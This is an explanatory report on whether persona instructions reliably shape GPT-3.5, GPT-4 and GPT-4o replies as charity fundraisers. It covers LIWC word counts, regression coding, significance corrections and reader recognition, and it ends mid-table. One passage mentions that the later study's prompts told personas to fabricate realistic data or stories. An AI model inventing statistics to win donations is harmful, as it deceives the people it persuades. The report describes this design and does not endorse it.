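# How reliably persona instructions control the attitude, authority and reasoning style of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

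## What is a persona instruction, and what would it mean for one to work reliably?

A persona instruction is text in a prompt that tells a language model what character, role or trait to adopt. It can name a job ("you are a tax adviser"), a manner ("be warm and brief") or a disposition ("you are a pessimist"). Developers write them because the same general-purpose model has to serve as a tutor in one product and a fundraiser in another, and because a chatbot's manner affects how much people trust it. Many developers first wrote persona instructions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT in 2022 and 2023.

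Checking whether a persona instruction worked takes much longer than writing one, partly because the model's replies vary by chance and partly because "worked" can mean at least five different things.

### How a chat request is built

A developer reaches these models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Each request contains a list of messages, each labeled with a role that shows where it came from. The system message holds the developer's instructions for the whole conversation, user messages hold what the person types, and assistant messages hold the model's replies. According to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for these requests, newer models use a "developer message" in place of the system message for the same purpose.

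A persona instruction usually sits near the top of the system message. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, recommends opening with a section headed "Identity" that describes the assistant's purpose, communication style and goals. For an imaginary river charity, it might read: "You are Robin, a fundraiser for the Alder River Trust. You are optimistic and authoritative." This text comes before the reply and makes some continuations more likely than others, without changing the model itself.

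A developer can also put the persona in a user message, where it should carry less weight. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models ought to behave, ranks developer instructions above user instructions and gives the model's own earlier replies no authority. That version came out long after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is a poor guide to how strictly they followed any such ranking.

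The model also has no memory between requests, which OpenAI's *Conversation state* calls "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the application sends the earlier messages again along with the new one. The request for a user's tenth question therefore contains the persona instruction once, followed by the nine earlier questions, their replies and the new question. In this report, a session is one conversation that starts with no earlier messages.

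### Why the same request gives different replies

A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

Developers can adjust how random the draw is with a setting called temperature, which in OpenAI's API runs from 0 to 2. If a token has score *z* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). Suppose the reply so far reads "The river is" and only three continuations are possible: "recovering" with a score of 2, "fragile" with 1 and "dying" with 0. At temperature 1, "recovering" comes up about 67% of the time and "dying" about 9%. Those figures change to 87% and under 2% at temperature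 0.5, and to 51% and 19% at temperature 2.

An instruction to be optimistic raises the score of words like "recovering". Unless the temperature is very low, the model will still sometimes produce "dying", and it then has to continue the reply from that word. A single reply, gloomy or cheerful, is therefore weak evidence of whether the instruction worked, so the test has to cover many replies.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model take the top-scoring token every time, which removes most, but not all, of the variation. OpenAI's API has also offered a "seed" setting meant to make repeated requests give the same result, but OpenAI warns that even then "determinism is not guaranteed". Testing reliability at zero also hides the variation that users will see if the finished product runs at a higher temperature.

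### Attitude, authority and reasoning style

*On the Effectiveness of Creating Conversational Agent Personalities Through Prompting* (Gu, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played fundraisers. The experiment used three traits drawn from research on charitable giving, each with two opposite poles. The replies below are invented, and each answers a person who has asked the Alder River Trust why anyone should donate.

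Attitude is a writer's outlook on the future, which runs from optimistic to pessimistic. A fundraiser with either outlook can be persuasive. An optimist asking for donations might write, "The otters are already coming back, and with your help the whole valley will follow." A pessimist might write, "Most of the fish have gone, and without money this winter we will lose the rest."

Authority ranges from authoritative, meaning dominant, to submissive, and doesn't refer to how much the speaker knows about the subject. "You should give today, and you should start with twenty euros" is authoritative, while "If you don't mind my asking, maybe you could spare a little?" is submissive.

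Reasoning style runs from analytical to affective. The Delft group linked analytical reasoning to statistical evidence and affective reasoning to details about an individual. An analytical reply might read, "Twenty euros clears forty metres of riverbank, and otter sightings double on cleared stretches." An affective one might read, "In March one of our volunteers found a cub tangled in fishing line and sat with it in the rain until the vet came." Here too, the label means less than it seems to, because a reply can quote figures and still reason badly.

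The example of the cub in the rain is an affective appeal, but it is also sad, so a reader or a program assessing attitude might well classify it as pessimistic. Almost any sentence reflects more than one trait, which makes it harder to set each trait separately.

### Five meanings of "reliable"

At minimum, a reliable persona instruction should shift replies in the intended direction, so that replies written under "optimistic" are on average more optimistic than replies written under "pessimistic". Researchers usually check this with a significance test, which estimates how often a gap at least this large would appear by chance if the instruction had no effect. A result of p < 0.05 means that such a gap would appear less than one time in twenty.

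An instruction can have a statistically significant effect that is too small for users to notice, because even a tiny difference will pass a significance test given enough replies. For example, if an instruction raises the share of positive words by 0.3 percentage points and a typical reply is 55 words long, the user sees one extra positive word every six replies.

A reliable persona instruction also has to work consistently across sessions, and an average score can hide inconsistency. If a model told to be commanding is commanding in eight conversations out of ten and apologetic in the other two, its average will look fine, but the customers in those two conversations won't get the intended persona.

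The instruction should also keep working when the model version changes. OpenAI issues dated, supposedly fixed versions called snapshots, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, and a developer who moves from one to the next wants to keep the same prompt. OpenAI's *Text generation* warns that even snapshots from the same model family may give different results.

The last requirement is separation, which means that setting one trait should not change the others. If the instruction "authoritative" also makes the fundraiser gloomier, the developer gets a change they did not ask for.

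Psychologists use "reliable" more narrowly. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) explains that a test is usually called reliable if its results are consistent and stable, and valid if it measures what it should. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. An instruction that asked for submission but produced the same bossy fundraiser every time would be reliable in this sense. The everyday sense, which also requires that the developer get the persona the instruction named, is more useful here.

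How much each demand matters depends on the job. A company running one chatbot on one snapshot doesn't need to worry about versions until that snapshot is retired. A researcher who wants to know whether optimism raises donations needs separation, because if the optimistic chatbot is also bossier, the researcher can't tell whether optimism caused any difference in donations.

### Turning a reply into numbers

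As a measure, the Delft group used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that scores text by counting words from psychological dictionaries, of which the current version has over 100. According to LIWC's *How It Works*, the program compares every word in a text with each dictionary and reports the matches as a percentage of all the words. For example, a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words scores 5.0% for positive emotion.

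Take the sentence "We are so happy to celebrate this with you, together." It has ten words. In a simplified count, with only a few entries in each dictionary:

| Dictionary | Matching words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | happy, celebrate | 20% |
| Achievement | celebrate | 10% |
| Affiliation | together | 10% |
| Personal pronouns | we, you | 20% |

The scores add up to 60%, although only five of the ten words matched anything, because "celebrate" belongs to two dictionaries and counts in both. This overlap is a serious problem when measuring the effects of personas. Gu and colleagues point out that words in their chatbots' replies fell into categories for both attitude and reasoning style. An instruction about reasoning can therefore appear to change attitude because the dictionaries overlap, regardless of how a human reader would judge the text.

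Counting words also ignores context. Adding "not" before "so happy" reverses the meaning but lowers the positive-emotion score only from 20% to about 18%. "Wonderful" still counts as positive in the sarcastic "Wonderful, another dead river". LIWC's makers call the program "a relatively crude instrument" and note that it counts "mad" as anger even in "he's mad for her". They argue that such errors matter less in longer texts, since a happy writer will use several happy words and few angry ones. That is reasonable for an essay, but they also advise some scepticism about any text under 25 to 50 words, and a chatbot told to be brief may well write replies that short.

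LIWC reports four of its scores, Analytic, Clout, Authentic and Tone, as percentiles from 1 to 99 rather than plain percentages. It calculates each by combining several word counts in a formula. A Tone score below 50 suggests a more negative text. Clout seems the closest to a measure of authority, since LIWC defines it as reflecting the relative social status, confidence or leadership that people display in their writing. It grew out of research on how people of different rank talk to each other, in which confident, high-status people said "you" often and "me" relatively little, so a reply that begins "I insist" may sound commanding without raising its Clout score. Analytic is based on function words, such as articles and prepositions, so a reply can include many statistics without scoring much higher on it.

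Hunter and Grant argue in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective* that the program appeals to people partly because it promises to analyse form and function together, automatically. For personas, form is easier to analyse than function. LIWC can show that the word "must" became more common, but whether the reply came across as authoritative depends on its readers.

Another way to measure a persona is to give the model a personality questionnaire, as Huang and colleagues did with the 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory, though this records how the model describes itself, not how it writes to a customer. Researchers can also ask human readers to rate the replies, which is the most direct test of whether the trait comes across. They can have another model act as judge, which OpenAI was already promoting as "model-graded evals" in *GPT-4*, its launch announcement for that model. Or they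 can give the model a task that involves choices, such as haggling over a price, and see whether the persona changes what it does.

### Reading the experiments

Two poles on each of three traits make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible personas. An experiment that runs every combination has a factorial design. Varying one factor at a time takes fewer runs but leaves most combinations untested. The number of settings in a factorial design grows quickly. Huang and colleagues varied the instructions, question wording, language, answer labels and answer order, which produced 2,500 settings for each model.

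The payoff is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose these are the average Tone scores for four personas:

| | Submissive | Authoritative |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 70 | 80 |
| Pessimistic | 40 | 30 |

A main effect is the change due to one trait instruction on its own, averaged here over the settings of the other. The optimistic personas average 75 and the pessimistic ones 35, so attitude has a main effect of 40 points. Authority has a main effect of zero, because both columns average 55. But the "authoritative" instruction made the optimist 10 points more positive and the pessimist 10 points more negative. This is an interaction, where the effect of one instruction depends on which others are present. Someone who tested authority only on optimists would have wrongly concluded that it makes the text more positive for pessimists too.

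R², which appears throughout this research, is the share of the variation in a measure that a statistical model accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Suppose two replies written under an optimistic instruction score 60 and 80 on Tone, and two written under a pessimistic instruction score 30 and 50. The overall average is 55, and the squared distances from it add up to 1,300. The squared distances from each pair's own average (70 and 40) add up to 400. The instruction therefore accounts for 900 of the 1,300, so R² is about 0.69.

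R² is often more useful to a developer than statistical significance, because it bears on how predictable the next reply is. An instruction can have a highly significant effect and an R² of 0.1, in which case it leaves nine tenths of the variation between replies unexplained. Some or all of that variation may come from differences between the questions. A fundraiser asked about dying otters will use darker words than one asked how to pay by card, whatever the persona, so a test script with varied questions will lower R² even if the model follows its instruction perfectly.

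## What happened when eight personas were run on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4?

Gu and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 to be optimistic or pessimistic changed its wording in the expected direction, and that the same instruction had a weaker effect on GPT-3.5. Their results for authority and reasoning style are much harder to interpret. Some seem to show the opposite of the expected effect, but the researchers did not publish enough detail for readers to be sure.

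The personas differed in 4 of 19 LIWC categories on GPT-3.5 and in 12 on GPT-4. GPT-4 probably did respond more strongly to the personas, but these counts make the gap look more certain than it is.

### The fundraiser and the script

The chatbots collected money for an invented charity, the Wildlife Bridge Foundation. Gu and colleagues wrote one core prompt and swapped a few words in it to make each persona. The prompt had four parts:

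1. Task: act as a charity solicitor.
2. Goal: get the other person to donate.
3. Rules: for example, give no web addresses and keep replies short.
4. Persona: a name, a personality (optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive), and an order to convince the donor with either emotion or logic.

Each trait was therefore described in only a word or two. The published template doesn't explain how a submissive fundraiser talks, so the model had to infer this. For reasoning style, the researchers defined "analytical" as offering statistical evidence, but the prompt called for "logic-based reasoning", which a model could provide without using any figures.

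All eight personas also had the same goal, so even the pessimist had to try to get a donation. That may have made them sound more alike than they would have in casual conversation. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) describes a test of agents prompted to be high or low on each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). A personality classifier separated the high and low agents most clearly in icebreaking chat, and less clearly in a negotiation and a survival exercise, where the agents had a task. Charity fundraising is more like the negotiation than the icebreaking chat.

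The researchers ran eight personas on each of two models, making 16 chatbots. They held ten sessions with each chatbot and sent the same ten lines every time, which they had distilled from pilot conversations with imagined donors. This produced 160 conversations and 1,600 replies, 100 per chatbot. Because the script was fixed, differences between chatbots can't come from differences between users. The drawback is that the "donor" said the same things however the fundraiser behaved, which a real donor would not do.

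To choose their measures, the researchers ran LIWC on the ten most popular and ten least popular petitions from Avaaz and Change.org, two petition websites, and noted which categories came up most. They then used earlier research to match categories to traits:

- Optimistic text should have more positive and fewer negative words, and fewer words of anxiety.
- Authoritative text should score higher on Clout, certainty words and all-or-none words such as "always" and "never". Submissive text should have more words of assent, such as "yes" and "okay".
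- Analytical text should score higher on Cognition (words about thinking), Analytic, Quantity and Numbers. Affective text should score higher on Emotion, Affect and Authentic.

They also expected an authoritative fundraiser to use phrases such as "must", "have to" and "should". None of the categories they chose to measure authority was designed to count those words, so a chatbot could have become much bossier in this way without the measures detecting it.

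### Turning eight personas into coefficients

Gu and colleagues analysed the scores with conjoint analysis, a method that market researchers use to estimate how much each feature of a product adds to its appeal. Here the features were the three traits, and a LIWC score took the place of appeal. For each category they fitted this equation:

M = β₀ + β₁(Attitude) + β₂(Authority) + β₃(Reasoning) + β₄(Attitude × Authority) + β₅(Attitude × Reasoning) + β₆(Reasoning × Authority) + β₇(Attitude × Authority × Reasoning) + ε

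M is the LIWC score, and β₀ is a baseline that reflects the model and the core prompt. The next three coefficients are main effects, and the last four are interactions. The error term, ε, is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

The equation has eight coefficients, one for each of the eight personas in number, so it can match every persona's average score exactly. The remaining variation, ε, is among texts written under the same persona. R² is therefore the share of the variation that lies between personas. On GPT-4, R² for Tone was 0.283, so about 72% of the variation in Tone was among texts written under identical instructions.

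Traits such as "optimistic" and "authoritative" have to be coded as numbers before they can be multiplied, and the choice of coding affects the answer. One common scheme codes the two poles of each trait as +1 and −1, which makes each main-effect coefficient half the gap between the poles, averaged over the other traits. Another codes them as 1 and 0, which makes the coefficient the whole gap, but only for personas whose other traits are set to 0. This is because, as Levy (2014) explains in *Using R formulae to test for main effects*, a main effect is the effect of one factor when the others equal zero.

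Applied to the invented Tone scores used earlier to illustrate interactions (80 and 70 for the authoritative and submissive optimists, 30 and 40 for the pessimists), the two schemes give different coefficients:

| | Coded +1 / −1 | Coded 1 / 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 20 | 30 |
| Authority | 0 | −10 |
| Attitude × Authority | 5 | 20 |

Authority has no main effect on Tone under one scheme but makes the text gloomier under the other. The order of the poles also matters. In an example from the statistics tutorial *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* (2018), swapping the order of two conditions changes the hypothesis that the regression tests, with no change to the data.

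Gu and colleagues did not state which coding scheme they used or which pole they treated as high. In the group's later GPT-4o experiment, *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), Genç, Niforatos and colleagues coded optimistic, authoritative and rational as +1 and their opposites as −1. The effect sizes below assume the same coding for the 2023 study, which is only a reasonable guess.

### Four categories and twelve

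This table gives the main effect of each trait on the categories the researchers had matched to it. One star means p < 0.05, two stars mean p < 0.01, and a dash means the effect was not significant, so Gu and colleagues left out the figure.

| Trait | LIWC category | GPT-3.5 effect | GPT-3.5 R² | GPT-4 effect | GPT-4 R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Tone | 0.334* | 0.315 | 1.278** | 0.283 |
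| Attitude | Affect | – | 0.123 | 0.688** | 0.273 |
| Attitude | Positive tone | – | 0.161 | 0.997** | 0.402 |
| Attitude | Negative tone | −0.082** | 0.281 | −0.308* | 0.338 |
| Attitude | Anxiety | – | 0.089 | −0.047** | 0.257 |
| Authority | Clout | – | 0.040 | 1.800** | 0.270 |
| Authority | Authentic | – | 0.083 | – | 0.120 |
| Authority | Personal pronouns | – | 0.228 | – | 0.112 |
| Authority | Certainty | – | 0.096 | −0.200* | 0.168 |
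| Authority | All-or-none | – | 0.227 | −0.148* | 0.168 |
| Authority | Assent | 0.211** | 0.987 | 0.424* | 0.967 |
| Reasoning | Cognition | – | 0.097 | 0.527* | 0.336 |
| Reasoning | Analytic | −1.750** | 0.201 | – | 0.142 |
| Reasoning | Authentic | – | 0.083 | – | 0.119 |
| Reasoning | Quantity | – | 0.136 | 0.291* | 0.129 |
| Reasoning | Numbers | – | 0.068 | – | 0.081 |
| Reasoning | Emotion | – | 0.153 | 0.159* | 0.332 |
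| Reasoning | Affect | – | 0.123 | – | 0.273 |

The main result is that 4 categories are starred for GPT-3.5 and 12 for GPT-4. Only Analytic is starred for GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4, which brings the paper's total to 13 distinguishing categories.

Counting stars ignores the direction of each effect, so a category in which "authoritative" made the text less authoritative counts as much as one in which the instruction worked. It also leaves out interactions. Three more categories on GPT-3.5 had a significant interaction but no significant main effect, so counting every category that responded to the prompts in any way would give 7 against 12.

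The table also makes it hard to separate the effects of the traits, because each row reports only the coefficients that involve its own trait. The Tone row, for instance, gives no main effect for authority, so readers can't tell whether authoritative fundraisers were gloomier on average. There are hints that such effects existed. On GPT-3.5, personal pronouns had an R² of 0.228, one of the higher values for that model, yet none of the coefficients involving authority was significant. Attitude or reasoning style probably changed how often the chatbot used "I" and "you", but the table leaves out those coefficients.

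### Attitude

On GPT-4, all five attitude categories shifted in the expected direction, if optimistic is the high pole. Optimistic fundraisers used about 20 more positive words per thousand than pessimistic ones, and about 6 fewer negative words. In 50-word replies, that is on average one more positive word per reply and one fewer negative word every three replies or so. A reader might well notice the difference in positive words, but not the difference in anxiety words, which was only about one per thousand.

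However, the five results overlap a good deal. LIWC calculates Tone by combining positive and negative tone. Affect is nearly their sum, since their coefficients, 0.997 and −0.308, add up to 0.689 and the coefficient for Affect is 0.688. Anxiety words are mostly negative words as well. So the five starred rows amount to roughly two findings, that optimists used more positive words and that they used fewer negative ones.

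The instruction had much smaller effects on GPT-3.5, though in the same direction. Pessimists used more negative words than optimists, but the difference was less than two per thousand words. The difference in positive words was not significant, and Tone differed by less than one point out of 99. Some of the instruction's effect on GPT-3.5 depended on the other traits in the prompt, and a main effect averages out that variation.

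### Authority

On GPT-4, Clout rose with authority, as the researchers had predicted, but the gap between the authoritative and submissive poles was small, at about 3.6 points out of 99. The other three significant results contradict the predictions. If authoritative is the high pole, GPT-4's authoritative fundraisers used fewer certainty words, fewer all-or-none words and more words of assent than its submissive ones. On GPT-3.5, only assent changed with the instruction, again contrary to the prediction.

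The results are less strange if the researchers coded submissive as the high pole. Certainty, all-or-none words and assent would then match the predictions, and Clout would be the only exception. Submissive wording could plausibly explain that exception. One of the paper's examples of such wording is "if it's okay with you". "Okay" is a word of assent, and frequent use of "you" raises Clout, so a chatbot that kept saying this phrase would score higher on both without being dominant.

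Other clues suggest that authoritative was the high end of the scale. The prompt template lists "authoritativeness" before "submissiveness", just as it lists "optimistic" before "pessimistic", and the later study coded authoritative as +1. The published numbers don't show which coding was used. Depending on the coding, either one or three of GPT-4's four significant authority effects went the intended way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the authority instruction changed GPT-4's wording, but not that it made the chatbot sound authoritative.

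### Reasoning style

Changing the coding doesn't make the GPT-4 results for reasoning style match the predictions. The researchers expected Cognition and Quantity to rise with analytical reasoning and Emotion to rise with affective reasoning, but all three rose together. Emotion therefore moved the wrong way if analytical is the high pole, and Cognition and Quantity did if affective is the high pole.

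The GPT-3.5 results are no clearer. The only significant one was a drop in Analytic of about 3.5 points from the low pole to the high pole. This fits the predictions if the high pole is affective and contradicts them if it is analytical. If the coding is the same for both models, two of the four significant reasoning effects match the predictions whichever pole is high.

Numbers and Authentic, the categories that should have been easiest to change, did not respond to the instructions on either model. The effect on Numbers was not significant, perhaps because the prompt contained the word "logic" but nothing about statistics. Authentic did not respond whether the researchers tested it against reasoning or against authority. LIWC's makers now regard Authentic as a sign of how little speakers monitor their own words, and they give prepared speeches as an example of text that scores low. A fundraising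 pitch may score low for the same reason, whatever persona delivers it.

Two replies that Gu and colleagues quote from GPT-3.5 suggest that the problem went beyond word counts. Both personas were optimistic and authoritative, and they differed only in reasoning style, one affective and the other analytical. Both replies open with "As someone who deeply cares about" and then mention the welfare or well-being of animals. The affective persona continues, "it breaks my heart to see their habitats destroyed". The analytical persona says, "I found my purpose in helping organizations" like this one, which is a slightly calmer personal story with no figures or argument. Two replies out of 1,600 prove little, but a person reading these two would also notice that the analytical instruction failed.

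The authors concluded that attitude mattered on both models, authority mattered more on GPT-4, and reasoning style had the least effect. This ranking is a fair description of how much the wording changed, but only the part about attitude accurately describes whether the chatbots did what the prompt asked.

### How many of the stars are luck?

The table contains 18 main-effect tests for each model. If the instructions had no effect, luck would still produce about 0.9 stars per model (5% of 18). GPT-3.5 has four stars and GPT-4 has twelve. If the tests were independent, luck would produce four or more only about 1% of the time, and twelve essentially never. The tests are not independent, since some of the categories share words and so tend to succeed or fail together. Even so, it is safe to conclude that the instructions affected GPT-4, and they probably affected GPT-3.5.

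Gu and colleagues report no correction for multiple tests, so it is harder to know which of their starred results to believe. Researchers who run many tests usually tighten the significance threshold for each one. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026), for example, checked 204 pairings of text features and personality traits in life stories written by GPT-4.1. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, 55 pairings passed.

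The Bonferroni threshold for 18 tests is about 0.0028, so any result with a single star, which has a p-value of at least 0.01, would fail. On GPT-4, that eliminates 7 of the 12 significant results, including everything for reasoning style and everything for authority except Clout. At most 5 results would remain significant on GPT-4 and at most 3 on GPT-3.5, so the gap between the models might narrow from 4 against 12 to 3 against 5.

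Bonferroni is a strict correction, and some researchers would choose a milder one. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), another study of simulated personas, uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for its main LIWC regressions. This method aims to limit the share of false positives among the results that pass, so it becomes more lenient when many tests have low p-values. It would keep GPT-4's five two-star results and might keep all twelve. The two-star results, which are Clout and four of the overlapping attitude categories, deserve the most trust.

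### Is GPT-4 really better at this?

Gu and colleagues write in their introduction that GPT-4 "outperforms" GPT-3.5 at following the prompted personalities. They are more careful in their discussion, where they warn that a wider range of significant categories "doesn't automatically imply superior overall performance" and suggest that overlap between LIWC's dictionaries may partly explain the wider range. The warning is right, and the mixed signs for authority and reasoning make it more important.

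Comparing the two counts can also mislead, because an effect can just reach the significance threshold on one model and just miss it on the other even though the two responded almost equally. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that this difference is often not significant itself. To compare the models properly, the researchers would have had to analyse them together and test whether each effect was larger on GPT-4.

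The published significance stars allow a rough version of that test for two of the attitude categories, assuming +1/−1 coding and scores averaged over each session. Because the design is balanced, all the coefficients for a category then have the same standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate), and the number of stars limits how large it can be. The attitude effect on Tone was 0.94 higher on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, or between 2.2 and 2.9 standard errors, so the difference is probably real. For negative tone, the gap is between 1.4 and 1.9 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about two.

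### What counts as one observation?

Gu and colleagues don't say whether they scored each reply separately or combined the replies in each session. Separate scoring would give 800 observations per model and combining would give 80, which changes what a low R² means. With seven terms in the equation, chance alone produces an average R² of about 0.01 for 800 observations and 0.09 for 80.

Many of the GPT-3.5 R² values are close to 0.09, such as 0.083 for Authentic, 0.089 for anxiety and 0.097 for Cognition, and none of these measures has a significant main effect in the table. These values look like noise from 80 sessions. If so, the R² values are somewhat too high. The standard adjustment for chance lowers GPT-4's 0.402 for positive tone to about 0.34, and its 0.270 for Clout to about 0.20.

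Session scores would also make the personas look steadier than they seem to a donor, who reads single replies. Combining ten replies smooths out the differences between them, so the persona would account for even less of the variation between single replies than it does between sessions.

LIWC's mistakes add more uncertainty. Hunter and Grant checked some of its categories by hand in posts by eight internet users. Precision was as low as 49.6%, so in some categories only about half of the words LIWC counted belonged there. Recall was as low as 41.7%, so in some categories it missed more than half of the words it should have found. Mistakes that affect every persona equally mostly hide real differences, but those that depend on the persona, such as counting the "hope" in a pessimist's "no hope" as positive, distort the comparison.

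### The assent row and the missing categories

The assent row of the table looks wrong. Its R² is 0.987 on GPT-3.5 and 0.967 on GPT-4, while no other category exceeds 0.402 on either model. If these values were right, texts written under the same persona would hardly have varied in how often they contained words like "yes" and "okay", which is hard to believe of a model that picks its words partly at random.

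A stock phrase could explain some of it. With +1/−1 coding, the coefficients for GPT-4 roughly match what would appear if one persona used about three words of assent per hundred and the other seven used almost none. If that persona put "if it's okay with you" into nearly every reply, R² could become very high. But the stars in this row are also inconsistent. The main effect of authority on GPT-4 is 0.424 with one star, while a smaller coefficient, −0.346, has two. That should not happen in a balanced design like this one under either of the usual coding schemes. A typing error is a likely explanation, and it would be unwise to rely on the assent results for either model until someone checks the data.

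The total of 19 categories is also puzzling, because the table has only 18 rows. Affect and Authentic each appear twice, so it covers 16 different categories. The three missing ones are positive emotion, tentativeness and words about the future, all of which the researchers had chosen as signs of attitude. They may have found no effect and left those rows out for space. The headline result of "12 of 19" includes these categories in its total and appears to count them as failures. Their results would still have been useful, because a fundraiser who talks about the future is close to what most people mean by an optimist.

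### Why nobody can repeat the experiment exactly

Gu and colleagues don't report several settings that could have changed the results. They don't give the temperature, which would have affected every R². They also don't say whether the persona went into the system message or a user message, or which snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they used.

The snapshot matters because OpenAI replaced both models that summer. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates*, the plain names "gpt-3.5-turbo" and "gpt-4" would switch to new snapshots on 27 June 2023, but developers could still request the March versions by their dated names. The paper appeared on 17 October, so "GPT-4" could mean either version. If the researchers used the plain name and kept running sessions after 27 June, it could mean both.

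OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 26 March 2026 as the date the company shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It scheduled the June version and the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and by November neither appeared among OpenAI's upcoming retirements. With those models gone, other teams can reuse the method but can't rerun the original experiment. They would need the original 1,600 replies or the code that analysed them to find out which way the authority scale ran or what happened in the assent row.

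## Do readers recognise the trait that was asked for?

People who chatted with GPT-4o personas usually recognised an optimist or a pessimist. They identified the reasoning style about three times in four, but authority only slightly more often than they would have by chance. These results come from the Delft group's follow-up to its 2023 experiment, which counted words and had no human readers.

Genç and colleagues kept the three traits and an invented wildlife charity but switched to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model when they collected their data. They ran LIWC on 800 test replies and asked 193 people to name the traits of a chatbot they had just talked to. They then had 360 people talk to the chatbots and decide how much to donate.

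### A much longer prompt

Gu and colleagues had described each trait in a word or two. The new prompts gave each trait a description and rules for behaviour and word choice. The submissive, emotional pessimist, for example, had to apologise, ask permission and defer to the user's better judgment. Its instructions for emotion included "sob when talking about dead animals". For pessimism, it had to avoid any mention of hope and believe that donations wouldn't matter because it was too late, although it still had to get a donation.

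The word rules drew on LIWC's manual and related research. Authoritative personas had to say "we" and "you" often, avoid "I" and ask no questions, while submissive ones had to do the opposite. Optimists had to use words from LIWC's positive-tone dictionary, pessimists from its negative-tone dictionary, and emotional personas from its emotion dictionaries. Rational personas had to cite statistics and research and use more articles and prepositions, which earlier work had linked to structured thinking. Every persona had to keep its replies under 50 words, and none could name its own traits, so readers couldn't find the answer in the text.

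These rules make the word counts partly circular. If a prompt asks for words from LIWC's positive list and LIWC then counts more of them, the model may only have followed a vocabulary rule.

### What the 800 replies contained

The researchers held ten conversations with each persona and typed "tell me more" at each of ten turns. They then correlated each LIWC score with the trait in the prompt, on a scale from −1 to 1. Positive values in this table mean that optimistic, authoritative or rational personas scored higher.

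| Trait | LIWC category | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Tone | 0.99 | < 0.001 |
| Attitude | Positive tone | 0.84 | < 0.01 |
| Attitude | Negative tone | −0.87 | < 0.01 |
| Attitude | Anxiety | −0.78 | 0.02 |
| Authority | "I", "me", "my" | −0.81 | 0.02 |
| Authority | Clout | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| Authority | "We", "us", "our" | 0.45 | > 0.1 |
| Authority | Certainty | −0.36 | > 0.1 |
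| Authority | All-or-none | −0.04 | > 0.1 |
| Reasoning | Affect | −0.94 | < 0.001 |
| Reasoning | Emotion | −0.89 | < 0.01 |
| Reasoning | Numbers | 0.93 | < 0.001 |

Attitude again had the clearest effect on wording. Reasoning style had given confusing results in 2023 but now had the expected effects. Emotional personas used more emotional words and rational ones used more numbers, although GPT-4o did not follow the rule about articles and prepositions. Much of the change is probably due to the new prompt, which asked for statistics and not just "logic", but the model had changed too. The extra numbers are not necessarily better evidence, because the general rules instructed the personas to fabricate realistic data or stories.

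Results were weakest for authority. Submissive personas said "I" more often, as their prompt required, but no other authority category reached significance. Contrary to expectation, certainty words tended to be more common in submissive personas than in authoritative ones. The same was true of GPT-4 in 2023, if "authoritative" was the high pole. The dictionary's contents may explain this. *PersonaLLM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives "really", "actually" and "real" as examples of certainty words, so a fundraiser who writes "I'm really sorry to ask" would score for certainty without sounding authoritative.

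### Why 0.99 can't be compared with the 2023 results

Differences in how the figures were calculated could explain most or all of the gap between a correlation of 0.99 and the R² of 0.283 that Gu and colleagues found for Tone on GPT-4.

The p-values from the follow-up fit correlations over only eight numbers, the average scores of the eight personas. The significance of a correlation *r* over *n* points depends on this quantity:

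t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

For Clout, r = 0.65 and n = 8 give t ≈ 2.1 and p ≈ 0.08, which matches the published p-value. If each of the 80 conversations had been a separate point, t would have been above 7 and p far below 0.001. With eight points, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant, so the Clout result may be a real effect that the test was too small to confirm.

Averaging replies makes the link between trait and score look much stronger, even though the model's behaviour is the same. Suppose an instruction raises a score by 5 points at one pole of the trait and lowers it by 5 at the other, and replies under the same instruction have a standard deviation (a typical distance from their average) of 20 points. Across single replies, the correlation is 5/√(25 + 400) ≈ 0.24, and R² is about 0.06. Averaging 100 independent replies for each persona reduces the standard deviation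 of the chance error to 20/√100 = 2, and the correlation rises to 5/√(25 + 4) ≈ 0.93.

The 2023 R² values also cover all three traits and their interactions, while each new correlation covers one trait. So the rise for Numbers, from an R² of 0.081 to a correlation of 0.93, doesn't measure how much better GPT-4o followed its instructions than GPT-4 did.

The new correlations are more useful for checking whether the traits were controlled separately. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance between persona averages that is associated with the trait in question. For Tone that share is 98%, so the authority and reasoning instructions hardly changed that score. For Clout it is 42%, so more than half of the variance came from the other traits, particular combinations of traits, or chance.

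### What 193 people recognised

Genç and colleagues ran a manipulation check, which tests whether people perceive the trait that the experimenter tried to create. They recruited 193 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each person talked to one persona for three minutes, then said whether it was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants could answer "I am not sure" to any of these, which the researchers counted as wrong.

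The number of unsure people below was worked out from the sample sizes in the researchers' significance tests, and the "without unsure" column excludes them.

| Trait | Correct | Unsure | Correct, without unsure | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
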